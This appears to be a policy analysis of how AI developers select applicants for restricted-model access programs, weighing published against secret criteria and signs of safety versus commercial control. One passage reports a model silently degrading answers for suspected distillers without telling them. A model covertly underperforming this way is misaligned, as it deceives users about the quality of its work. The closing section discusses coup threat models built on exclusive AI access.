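Publishing eligibility criteria helps attackers more if applicants only have to make certain statements, because a dishonest applicant then knows what to say. If the criteria instead require facts that someone else can confirm, publishing them mostly shows such an applicant what it lacks. Governments that control access to dangerous germs, sensitive exports and genetic data have had to decide which parts of their rules to publish, and AI developers can learn from their choices.

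### The case for discretion

Once a developer publishes an exact threshold, an attacker knows how much evidence is enough. A reviewer with discretion can still refuse an applicant whose documents meet the threshold but whose account of its work makes no sense.

Risks can also change faster than published criteria. OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber less than three months after GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and rated it one level more dangerous. An entry threshold that suited the first model could have been too low for the second at launch. A company that had promised to admit everyone who met it would then have had to break its promise or take a risk it considered too high.

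Some good reasons for a refusal have to stay secret. Suppose an intelligence agency warns a developer that a small research company is a front for a foreign military. If the developer explains its refusal, the people behind the company learn that somebody has identified them and may work out how. Giving no explanation can also reveal this if every other refused applicant gets one.

Discretion can also help honest applicants, because any precise rule excludes some people it should admit. A reviewer who could consider a testing firm's work might admit an excellent firm that is one certificate short of meeting Anthropic's Red Team rules.

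### The case for rules

Applicants who know the criteria can prepare to meet them, and those who clearly fall short can save everyone's time by not applying. Published criteria also constrain the reviewers. If a sales team presses a reviewer to approve a favorite customer, the reviewer can point to the condition the customer hasn't met. After a refusal, the applicant can check its documents against the criteria to see whether the reviewer made a mistake.

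Sometimes the developer wants applicants to change their practices to meet a criterion. A hospital that buys hardware security keys only because Anthropic requires them still becomes harder to break into.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice between the two as an economic problem. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance, but standards take more work to use because each driver has to guess what counts as unreasonable and each judge has to decide.

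Rules therefore make most sense when many similar cases come up. If a developer spends 600 hours writing detailed evidence rules, and each application then takes the applicant two hours less and the reviewer one hour less, the time saved matches the time spent after 200 applications. Daybreak has approved far more customers than that, so OpenAI could probably justify the effort for its lower tier. Anthropic's Specialized Access may attract only a few dozen applicants with little in common, so a standard is more reasonable there.

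Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as a separate question from its timing. A developer could publish a one-line rule that admits any firm with a certain accreditation, or it could give its reviewers a secret 40-item score sheet. The score sheet is far more detailed, but applicants experience it as a standard because they learn what it contains only from the decisions.

This analysis doesn't settle the problem of attackers, however. One advantage it lists for rules is that people find them easier to follow, but the same clarity helps attackers who only pretend to qualify.

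### What happens when applicants study the rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged can change how they appear to get a better result. The standard example is a bank deciding whether to approve loans. Applicants may open extra credit cards to improve their scores, although this doesn't make them more likely to repay. If the bank knows how much applicants can raise their scores this way, it can require a higher score to compensate.

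The same reasoning applies to access. Suppose 1,000 firms apply to a developer that scores their security work from 0 to 100. There are 10 firms at each point on the scale, and the developer wants to admit the 500 best, which have true scores of 50 or more. Any firm can raise its score by up to 10 points through presentation alone, and will do so if it thinks this will get it in. The developer therefore sets the passing score at 60.

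If the bar is public, firms with true scores between 50 and 60 improve their presentation just enough to reach 60. Firms below 50 can't reach it, so the developer makes no mistakes. If the bar is secret and firms believe it is 55, those between 50 and 55 raise their scores only to 55, and those between 55 and 60 do nothing because they think they already pass. The developer then refuses all 100 firms between 50 and 60, though it wanted to admit them.

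| Developer's bar | Public bar | Secret bar, firms guess 5 points too low | Secret bar, firms guess 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, which allows for presentation | No mistakes | 100 good firms refused | 50 good firms refused |
| 50, which doesn't | 100 weak firms admitted | No mistakes | 50 weak firms admitted |

Keeping the criteria secret helps the developer in the second row, where it forgot to allow for how applicants present themselves, but does harm in the first row, where the developer had already solved that problem by raising the threshold.

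Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this effect in general. They compared a decision-maker's error rate when people respond to the true rule, f, with its error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, f̂, which they learn from other people's results. They called the difference the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

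In the first row of the table, where the guess is 5 points too low, the difference is 10% − 0%, or 10 percentage points. The difference is negative in the second row.

The paper proves that hiding a rule must increase errors if secrecy changes the result for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. For example, if the published rule gets 5% of cases wrong, hiding it can correct at most that 5%. If hiding it changes the result for more than 10% of people, then more than 5% must go from right to wrong, so secrecy creates more errors than it corrects.

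Even good guesses may not prevent the damage. In the invented example, firms that believed the bar was 59 would do as badly as those that believed it was 55, because both would aim below the actual bar of 60. Ghalme and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with one score per person. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when people had seen only a few earlier results. It leveled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100, though their estimates of the rule were by then very close.

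They also ran a test using 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, with simulated changes to the applications. Keeping the rule secret lowered the decision-maker's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had little information, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096 earlier results. When applicants had little information, about half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a public rule failed under the secret one.

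Applicants who knew few other borrowers were at a particular disadvantage because they had fewer results to learn from. A small security firm with no contacts at Anthropic or among its approved members would be in a similar position. Competitors who know several approved firms can ask them what worked.

### How far the result applies to AI access

The model's assumptions fit trusted access imperfectly. It assumes that the decision-maker knows how hard it is for people to change how they appear to it, and has set its rule accordingly. It also assumes that people change only how they appear, without improving, and that every mistake is equally bad.

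The last assumption matters most here. Ghalme and colleagues show that, in their model, secrecy only changes approvals to refusals, so hiding a rule never lets in an attacker whom the same rule would have kept out if it were public. Suppose secrecy causes 99 honest firms to lose access, along with one that would have misused the AI model. Accuracy has fallen, but a developer that considers admitting one attacker worse than refusing 99 honest firms would still prefer secrecy. That preference is defensible in biology, where a mistaken approval could contribute to an outbreak.

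A developer could be just as cautious by publishing stricter criteria, though. Stricter criteria would exclude the firms with the weakest evidence, whereas secret criteria exclude the firms that are bad at guessing what the criteria are. A well-funded attacker might guess better than an honest three-person firm because it can pay to study many earlier decisions.

Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when rules keep changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the next newer one. In some settings, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. In others, the multiplier is the largest number of different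 starting profiles that people can make look the same.

An applicant who relies on a colleague's experience from before the October changes to Anthropic's program is in a similar position. But the multipliers describe the worst case, and Shao and colleagues assume that the decision-maker learns the truth about each person after deciding. An AI developer rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused was honest.

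A developer can also publish part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification (2024)* shows that partial disclosure can improve a decision-maker's accuracy by giving qualified people enough information to pass without giving unqualified people enough. This works well when honest applicants already have the right evidence and only need to know that it counts. Once the developer names an accreditation it accepts, a testing firm that holds it can attach it in minutes, while someone without it would have to go through an outside examination.

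### Evidence that attackers can't simply assert

The risk of publishing a criterion depends largely on the evidence applicants must provide to meet it. An attacker can claim to do defensive work as easily as a defender can. Publishing the preferred wording for that claim would help attackers, but keeping it secret gives little protection, because anyone can guess that an application to a security program should mention defense.

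Evidence is stronger when the reviewer can confirm it with a source the applicant doesn't control, such as a business registry or the body that issued a certificate. It is stronger still when it is much harder for an attacker to obtain than for an honest applicant. A multi-year record of work for identifiable clients has this advantage, since an honest firm builds one in the normal course of business. A large application fee lacks it because a criminal group might pay the fee more easily than a volunteer project could.

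Proof of identity or skill doesn't show what an applicant intends to do, so developers also need evidence of accountability, such as a senior person at the organization who takes responsibility for how it uses the model.

Most of the evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access can be checked, so publishing the rules probably gives attackers little. Both requirements on OpenAI's Daybreak form are promises by the applicant, though OpenAI also does its own business check. If a developer fears that publishing a criterion would make it useless, it would often be better to require stronger evidence than to keep the criterion secret.

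### Four established gatekeepers

Three US government programs and one area of European law deal with a similar problem. They show which parts of their rules gatekeepers have been willing to publish, though none is an experiment comparing public rules with secret ones.

| | Published criteria | Members | Refusals and review | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent program | Legal grounds for mandatory and optional refusal | Law protects the identity and location of registered laboratories | Written appeal within 180 days | The intelligence behind a suspicion |
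| US Validated End-User program | Required information and a list of factors | Public list of companies and eligible items | A refused company can seek ordinary export licenses | The agencies' assessments of a company |
| NIH genetic data | Minimum credentials and limits on each dataset's use | Public names and research summaries | A reason for each rejection, and a chance to resubmit | Research participants' data |
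| EU selective distribution | Objective, uniform criteria, which the seller need not publish | No general duty to publish | Complaint to a competition authority or a lawsuit | Business secrets |

#### Dangerous pathogens

Select agents are germs and toxins that the US government considers especially dangerous, such as Ebola virus. Before a laboratory can let someone work with them, the FBI must complete a security risk assessment of that person. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the categories of "restricted person" whom the program must refuse, including fugitives, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and people dishonorably discharged from the armed forces.

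Publishing this list gives an attacker little help, because knowing that a conviction is disqualifying doesn't remove it from their record. The evidence also comes from sources the applicant doesn't control. According to the FBI's *BRAG SRA Overview*, analysts take fingerprints and search criminal, immigration and national security databases.

The program may also refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of certain terrorist crimes or of being an agent of a foreign power. It publishes this ground without revealing whom the agencies suspect or why. Confidential intelligence therefore justifies withholding evidence in particular cases, but not the whole list of grounds.

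A refused person can appeal in writing, stating the facts that support the appeal, and can ask the FBI for a copy of their records. They remain restricted during the appeal, so a suspect can't gain temporary access to a pathogen by appealing. Approval lasts up to three years, but the program can cancel it at any time if relevant new information appears. The program can also consider urgent requests, for instance during a public health emergency.

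Like other precise rules, the list produces some wrong results. The *FAQ* sets no time limit on convictions, so a decades-old offense unrelated to biology can keep out a reliable scientist, while a dangerous person with a clean record can pass. For the most dangerous agents, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* adds a second check, in which the laboratory assesses whether a person is suitable. The basic conditions can therefore stay public while the laboratory uses its judgment on individual cases.

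#### Sensitive exports

The Validated End-User program lets approved foreign companies receive certain US-controlled goods without a separate export license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs it with other agencies. When the bureau extended the program to data centers, it promised in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) to review applications under "detailed and verifiable criteria".

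Parts of the rule are less precise than this promise suggests. Under the regulation on the Bureau of Industry and Security website, the review committee will consider "a range of information". In one edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the first factor listed is the company's record of exclusively civil work. A company can check its own record, but it can't tell how the committee will weigh it against the other factors.

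The program is clearer about who decides. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* names the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce as members of the committee. Members must all agree to admit a company, but a majority vote is enough to remove it. Attackers gain nothing useful from knowing this, and applicants learn that one department's objection is enough to block them. By contrast, Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if it and the government disagree about an application for Specialized Access.

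The bureau also publishes the names of approved companies and the goods each may receive, partly because exporters need to know which shipments qualify. A company outside the program can still apply for individual licenses, so a refusal is more an inconvenience than a loss of access. A defender that Anthropic refuses has a weaker fallback, because publicly available models block much of the work it wanted to do.

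#### Genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to genetic data from research participants through a database called dbGaP. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, applicants must be permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher. An official at their institution has to approve and sign the request before an NIH committee reviews it. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can't apply, but they can work on a project that an eligible researcher supervises.

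NIH tells rejected applicants why they were rejected, and they can correct the problem and resubmit. It also publishes the most common reasons for rejection, such as an ethics approval letter that doesn't meet the requirements or a research plan that doesn't fit the limits on a dataset. AI developers could publish a similar list without naming anyone or revealing how they detect fraud.

In its data use agreement, NIH still reserves the right to reject a request or end a project because of possible harm to participants or national security, or "for any reason at NIH's discretion". That clause is as broad as anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms. But NIH also gives applicants specific criteria and an explanation, so it would have to write down its reason if it relied on the clause.

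The same agreement lets NIH post each approved researcher's name, institution and project summary online, so outsiders can see what kinds of project succeed. NIH has also published request totals, and an older set shows 20,272 approvals out of 30,374 submissions since 2007. Some of the remaining third may have been waiting for a decision or a revision, so these totals don't give a refusal rate. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published less than this about their cyber programs.

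NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests by July 2018, or about one in 1,100. This counts only violations that NIH identified, so it can't show that public criteria are safe. But a gatekeeper can publish its failures, as NIH also did in its *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), which describes the cases without names and includes the agency's own mistakes. Committees approved some requests in error, and in one case a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval. Researchers who went beyond their approved project typically lost access for three to six months.

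NIH's experience also weakens the argument that public rules can't keep up with new risks. On 2 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access two days later. The short notice was hard on researchers in the middle of a project, but the rule was public, dated and easy to understand. NIH gives more notice when it can. In September 2025, NIH (2025) gave its data repositories about five weeks to adopt standard access processes and five months to meet new transparency standards. Its *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) opens with a change log, which neither AI developer's help page has.

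#### Selective distribution in Europe

Some manufacturers sell only through dealers they approve. EU competition law limits how they choose these dealers, because a manufacturer could use the approval process to keep out discount sellers. In *Metro v Commission* (1977), the European Court of Justice considered the electronics maker SABA's refusal to supply a cash-and-carry wholesaler.

Metro lost, but the judgment set out a test that courts still use. Selective distribution can comply with competition rules if the manufacturer chooses dealers by objective standards of quality, such as the technical skills of their staff and the suitability of their premises. The manufacturer must set the same standards for all potential dealers and apply them without discrimination. Later judgments added that the product must need this kind of distribution and that the criteria must not go further than necessary.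 A system that fails the test may still qualify for an exemption, for example if the companies involved have small market shares.

The law doesn't always require publication. In *Auto 24 v Jaguar Land Rover France* (2012), a case about car dealers under one of these exemptions, the Court held that it must be possible to verify the precise content of the selection criteria. But it said the manufacturer need not publish them, because publication could expose business secrets or make collusion easier. A refused dealer can try to get the criteria examined by complaining to a competition authority or suing. This model relies on an outsider with legal power to check the criteria. Applicants turned down by an AI developer generally have no such outsider to turn to.

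### What an AI developer could publish

The comparison suggests that most parts of an admission rule could be public at little risk.

| Part of the rule | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply, and for what work | Yes | Attackers learn little that they couldn't guess |
| Accepted documents | Yes, if an outside source can confirm them | Honest applicants can prepare, and a false claim can fail the check |
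| Required security controls | Yes, in enough detail to install them | Applicants who adapt become harder to attack |
| Grounds for refusal | Yes, as categories | The select agent program publishes its grounds without its intelligence |
| Who decides, how long it takes and how to seek review | Yes | This information doesn't help anyone pass |
| Numbers of approvals and refusals | Yes, by type of applicant | Totals don't identify anyone if the groups are large enough |
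| Names of members | Sometimes | A list helps outsiders compare decisions but may point attackers to targets |
| Methods of detecting forged documents and misuse | No | Attackers could use them to avoid detection |
| Intelligence about a particular applicant | No, but an independent reviewer should see it | Disclosure could expose the source |

Whether to publish members' names should depend on what the members hold. NIH can name researchers without exposing the data they study, while a list of laboratories that store dangerous germs could help a thief. Cyber defenders fall between these cases, so a developer could publish how many members it has in each sector and let each member decide whether to be named.

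Refusals based on intelligence need the most care. If a developer cites a "security concern" only when an agency has warned it about an applicant, the applicant can infer the warning. The developer could use the same category for several kinds of concern, including suspected forgery and unexplained ownership. An independent reviewer bound to secrecy could then check whether the evidence supports the refusal, without disclosing that evidence to the applicant.

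Developers also keep control of the model after granting access, a protection that the other gatekeepers lack. NIH has to ask researchers to destroy data they shouldn't have downloaded, and it relies on them to confirm that they have. An AI developer runs the model on its own servers or a partner's, can monitor many of its users, and can cut off an account within minutes. An attacker who learns the entry rules and gets through still faces a second set of checks, whose details the developer can keep secret. This protection is weaker for customers with zero data retention, and it can't undo harm already done with the model's answers.

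### Where the gatekeeper is a private seller

A company can't fully copy the government programs. The select agent program can rely on a short public list of disqualifying facts because the FBI can search national security databases. Anthropic and OpenAI have no general right to search them, so they depend more on information from applicants and public registries. A developer that can't check applicants as well has somewhat more reason to keep part of its process confidential. Joint review with the government makes checking easier for Anthropic's top tier, but the agencies could share only what the law allows.

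The government programs also have limits that the companies don't. Congress defined "restricted person", so a reviewer can't add a category to suit a particular case, and the regulations include a right to appeal. No law appears to have required Anthropic to explain why it removed its public list of reasons for ineligibility.

Developers also have a commercial interest in whom they admit. A developer may gain revenue from one applicant and face competition from another, whereas NIH doesn't earn more by approving a large university and has no competing product that a refused researcher might threaten. This gives applicants more reason to want a developer's criteria in writing, but it also gives the developer more reason to keep them vague, because a precise public rule could oblige it to admit a rival or turn away a valuable customer.

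European distribution law is the only one of the four regimes designed for private sellers, but it protects competition among dealers, and most trusted access customers use the model themselves. The closest match is a security firm that wants to build a restricted model into services for its clients. Even then, a court applying the *Metro* test would have to decide whether the risk of misuse justifies stricter criteria than those for selling televisions. A developer could voluntarily adopt the test's main requirements by setting the same objective conditions for every firm and letting an outside body check how it applies them.

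## What do the patterns say about safety and control?

A trusted access program can serve safety, control or both. The safety hypothesis is that a developer's restrictions depend on the risk each applicant poses. The control hypothesis is that they reflect the developer's desire to choose who has the capability. The developer may have commercial reasons for this, such as rewarding a large customer or holding back a rival, or may sincerely believe that it is the best judge of who should have powerful tools.

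### Telling the hypotheses apart

The two hypotheses predict different decisions by the developer when one fact about an applicant changes. If safety drives the decision, a testing firm becomes more likely to get access when it fixes its weak login system, but not when it doubles its spending on the developer's products. If control drives the decision, the spending helps and the login system matters much less.

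A single program can select firms by both risk and the developer's interest. Suppose 500 firms apply for 100 places. The developer turns away 200 firms with poor security, then gives the places to its 100 biggest customers among the other 300. The developer could truthfully say that it refused every unsafe firm, even though a critic would be right that it favored its customers.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether risk or the developer's interest usually decides cases where the two conflict. A program is safety-led if risk does, and control-led if the developer's interest does. Decisions about most applicants reveal little, because an applicant such as a well-run bank is both a low risk and a valuable customer. An outsider would learn more from how the program treats a careful start-up that competes with the developer, or a big spender with sloppy security.

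Some restrictions serve both safety and control. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, gave weaker answers to users who seemed to be distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs. Fable notified users when its other safeguards took effect but not when this one did, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible two days after the release. Distillation helps rivals catch up cheaply, so the safeguard protected Anthropic's business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also treats large-scale distillation as a national security problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

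Other restrictions may have little to do with either hypothesis. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that every additional user of a leading model takes up scarce computing power. A developer short of chips has to turn some customers away even if they are safe.

### How much one clue is worth

A clue supports whichever hypothesis makes it more likely. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

likelihood ratio = chance of the clue in a safety-led program ÷ chance of the clue in a control-led program

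odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of safety-led programs and 30% of control-led programs have clear public rules. These percentages, like the others in this section, are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Clear rules would then be twice as common in safety-led programs, so someone who began with even odds and saw that a program had clear rules should move to 2 to 1 in favor of safety, a probability of about 67%. If the program has no clear rules, the relevant shares are 40% and 70%. The odds become 4 to 7, and the probability of safety falls to about 36%.

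Neither result is decisive. A skeptic who started with odds of 1 to 3 for safety over control would move only to 2 to 3 after seeing clear rules, and would still think control more likely. The answer also depends on the guess that control-led developers seldom publish clear rules. If half of them do, perhaps because it is good publicity, the ratio falls to 1.2.

Programs tend to pass the four tests (publicity, stability, consistency and review) together. A developer with a large legal department and thousands of customers will probably write clear rules, date its changes and handle complaints properly, whatever its motives. If each test doubled the odds, repeating the calculation for all four would give 16 to 1, which is much too high because the tests overlap.

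For example, suppose that 90% of programs with clear rules keep their rules stable, and that 20% of programs without clear rules do. Suppose also that these shares are the same for safety-led and control-led programs.

| Clue | Safety-led programs | Control-led programs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Stable rules | 62% | 41% | About 1.5 |
| Both, by multiplying the two ratios | | | About 3 (wrong) |
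| Both, by counting the programs that have both | 54% | 27% | 2 |

Stability adds no evidence here for someone who already knows the rules are clear, although it looks useful on its own. An observer should judge each new clue by how likely it is given everything they have already seen.

### Five patterns

#### Clear rules

Public, stable and consistently applied rules suggest that a developer is motivated by safety, because it gives up some control by adopting them. For example, it can't easily refuse a competitor that meets every published condition.

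A developer can write clear rules to fit the firms it already prefers. Suppose it wants to admit its 40 largest customers, notices that they all have more than 1,000 employees, and makes that the minimum size. It could then publish this rule and apply it without exception for years.

An applicant can test whether a rule such as a minimum company size serves safety by offering other evidence of the same quality. A firm with 30 employees might show that it checks its staff's backgrounds and has an outside company monitor their use of the model. If the developer still refuses access and can't name a risk that these measures fail to address, the size requirement probably serves some other purpose.

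Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access do fairly well here, since a small firm can qualify through an accreditation, credit for finding a flaw, or its work for clients. Google appears to require that Fairwind applicants be Google Cloud customers, which does less well, although there is a technical reason for it.

#### Broad factors

When a developer publishes eligibility factors but keeps wide discretion, outsiders learn little about whether it is motivated by safety or control. A safety motive would lead it to want discretion to refuse applicants who only look good on paper, and a control motive to favor its friends. Developers with either motive are probably about equally likely to adopt this policy.

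A reviewer might use discretion well, for example by immediately admitting a hospital that is under attack but has incomplete paperwork. To tell good judgment from favoritism, an auditor would need the reasons reviewers wrote down at the time. The auditor could then check whether a hospital that had never been a customer got the same help.

In its April announcement, OpenAI said it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The identity checks for individuals mostly fit that principle, but the suitability review for organizations, whose standard is unpublished, fits it less well. The statement is weak evidence about motive, since a company motivated by control could also have written it, but outsiders can compare it with what OpenAI does.

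#### Uneven application

When a developer publishes detailed rules and then makes exceptions, the exceptions are suspicious mainly if they favor one group, because programs motivated by safety also make random mistakes.

Suppose a developer overlooks a missing document for ten applicants, and half of all applicants with a missing document are large customers. Five or six large customers among the ten would be no sign of bias, but nine or ten would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

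Exceptions for large customers wouldn't prove that the criteria are about control, because the developer may know those customers better and have a real reason to trust them. But if small customers with equally long, clean records don't get the same exceptions, familiarity doesn't explain the difference.

#### Private start

Private criteria during a short first phase are weak evidence for either hypothesis, because both kinds of developer might pick the first users by hand. Urgency is a good reason to do so. The Stimson Center, a think tank that opposes long-term restrictions, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

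How a restricted-access phase ends is better evidence of whether a developer is motivated by safety or control than how it starts. A safety-led developer can be expected to publish rules once it has had time to write them, or open the model to everyone once it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT‑2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and later released it in full.

Giving selected defenders a head start can justify choosing them in private only until attackers can get the capability elsewhere. In June, Anthropic estimated that other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the leading ones by 6 to 9 months. About nine months is therefore a reasonable, though generous, limit on private selection.

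Short private phases can also add up across models. Leicht expects each new model to go first to trusted defenders, then to vetted customers and then to everyone else, by which time the next model will have started the same process. If a new model arrived every six months and each private phase lasted six months, outsiders would always be one model behind. The time spent in private phases should therefore be counted across all of a developer's models rather than restarted with each one.

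#### Lasting secrecy

Criteria that stay private over time suggest control more strongly than the other patterns do, because urgency no longer explains why they are unpublished. If half of control-led programs and a fifth of safety-led ones kept their criteria private this way, the likelihood ratio of safety to control would be 0.4, and even odds would become 2 to 5.

The innocent explanations are that a program has too few similar applicants for a general rule, or that its criteria would reveal secret intelligence.

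A developer could support either explanation by showing its criteria and decisions to an independent reviewer in confidence. A developer that only wants to protect intelligence would lose little by doing this, while one that wants to choose freely would lose a lot. A refusal wouldn't be conclusive, since a cautious developer might fear leaks, but it would be hard to justify for long.

### When the government chooses

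Some restrictions reflect the government's wishes more than the developer's. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, described a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Telling the government who is participating is different from asking for its approval, so it isn't clear who had the final say.

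OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July. The episode is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to choose who got the model. It isn't strong evidence of concern for safety either, because a wider launch would have earned more money.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. Officially, developers take part in the government's reviews voluntarily. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's "trusted partner" program as one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

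The same two hypotheses apply to officials. They had a real security concern, since Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could help attackers. But there are also signs of other interests:

- Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, and describes such models as new instruments of American influence.
- The export controls on Anthropic came after a public dispute over military use of Claude. The Stimson Center says this raised understandable concerns that officials could use safety rules to discipline a company.
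- RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defense think tank, sees Anthropic as the public example of what the government can do.
- Leicht suggests that an intelligence agency with a stock of secret software flaws would like to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can use them before anyone repairs them.

These patterns don't show why officials made a particular decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, and frequent reversals are hard to explain by any consistent aim. When the company and the government decide together, as they do for Specialized Access, an outsider can't tell whose motives a refusal reflects.

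### Where each program fits

The table gives the closest pattern for each program on the dates shown. "Confidence" refers to the pattern, not the motive. An empty last cell means the evidence favors neither hypothesis.

| Program | Date | Closest pattern | Confidence | Leans toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Project Glasswing | April to October 2026 | Private start | High | |
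| Cyber Verification Program, original version | April to September 2026 | Broad factors | Medium | |
| Defense Access | 2 December 2026 | Clear rules | Medium | Safety, slightly |
| Red Team Access | 2 December 2026 | Clear rules | Medium | Safety, slightly |
| Specialized Access | 2 December 2026 | Broad factors | High | |
| Approval to serve customers | 2 December 2026 | Broad factors | Medium | |
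| Mythos through Claude Security | August to November 2026 | Clear rules | Medium | |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | September 2026 | Private start | Low | |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | 30 November 2026 | Clear rules, perhaps unevenly applied | Low | |
| Daybreak Blue and Red, organizations | 30 November 2026 | Broad factors | High | |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol preview | 26 June to early July 2026 | Private start, at the government's request | High | |
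| GPT‑6 Astra's advanced security features | September 2026 | Private start | High | |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | November 2026 | Private start | High | |
| Daybreak Cyber Partner Program | June to November 2026 | Private start | Medium | Control, slightly |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | 2026 | Broad factors or lasting secrecy | Low | |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | September 2026 | Broad factors | Medium | |
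| GPT‑Rosalind programs | April to July 2026 | Broad factors | Medium | |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 2026 | Private start | High | |
| Fairwind Program | September 2026 onward | Private start | Medium | |

No program gets high confidence for clear rules, because that pattern requires consistent application and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes refusal data.

Red Team Access seems only slightly more likely to be safety-led than control-led, because the unexplained removal of an appeal form is some evidence of control. If we start from even odds and assume that Anthropic's detailed evidence rules are twice as likely in a safety-led program, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of safety. If, among programs with rules this detailed, 30% of safety-led ones and 45% of control-led ones would remove an appeal form without explanation, the removal multiplies those odds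 by 30 ÷ 45, or two-thirds, which lowers them to 4 to 3. A reader who thinks the form disappeared in a routine rewrite would use a ratio closer to 1, and the odds would stay close to 2 to 1.

Access to Mythos through Claude Security also has a clear rule, but the Enterprise plan requirement could be there for safety or sales reasons, so the last cell is empty.

The partner program leans slightly toward control. Urgency explains little about the program, because firms build products over months and OpenAI has time to publish what makes a firm "a good fit". OpenAI also promotes the competitive advantage that partners gain. The lean is only slight because letting a firm use a restricted model for its clients does add risk, and because the partners include direct competitors. If OpenAI published a standard that unknown firms could meet, the program would lean much less toward control.

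No program in the table is a clear case of lasting secrecy. The life-science program at OpenAI comes closest, but OpenAI publishes some of the factors it weighs, and the program's start date is uncertain. Most of the other programs that select participants privately are less than nine months old. If Google or OpenAI still disclose as little about how they select applicants by mid-2027, that would be stronger evidence of control.

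### Concentrated power without bad motives

Some people criticize restricted access without accusing the developers of bad intentions. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls Anthropic's limits on Mythos sensible and accepts that the company is acting responsibly, but still warns of the danger in letting one company decide who gets the capability.

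The post builds on work by the research group Forethought, which treats exclusive access to very capable AI as one way a small group could seize power. A model that finds and exploits flaws by itself lets fewer people disrupt a country's systems during a crisis or, in the most extreme case, take over or disable autonomous weapons. Project Glasswing reduces this danger by giving defenders time to fix flaws. But it also leaves Anthropic deciding whose systems get that protection, and gives anyone planning a coup a reason to pressure or infiltrate the company.

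*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls the underlying mechanism "asymmetric software access", meaning only one or a few actors can use the most advanced systems. The coup scenario is speculative, partly because it assumes that armies will depend on autonomous weapons. The concern about accountability is more immediate, because a hospital or a foreign government may already need a tool that one company can refuse to provide.

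The LessWrong post *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power* predicts more broadly that the public will probably never again have the most capable model of the day. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have released Fable 5 and GPT‑6 Astra to the public with their most dangerous abilities blocked. These releases don't refute the prediction, because the post counts weakened public versions as part of the same trend. Commenters disagreed about whether the trend is bad. One thought regulating roughly four companies would be easier than regulating billions of users, while another suspected that calling a model too dangerous to release was good marketing.

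Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but worries about a "permissioned frontier" where researchers need a company's consent to do leading work. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which works better when more people can look for them. He proposes a shared research organization with its own computing power and access to the best models. Such an organization could weaken the companies' control over research, but it would also need its own criteria for deciding whom to admit.

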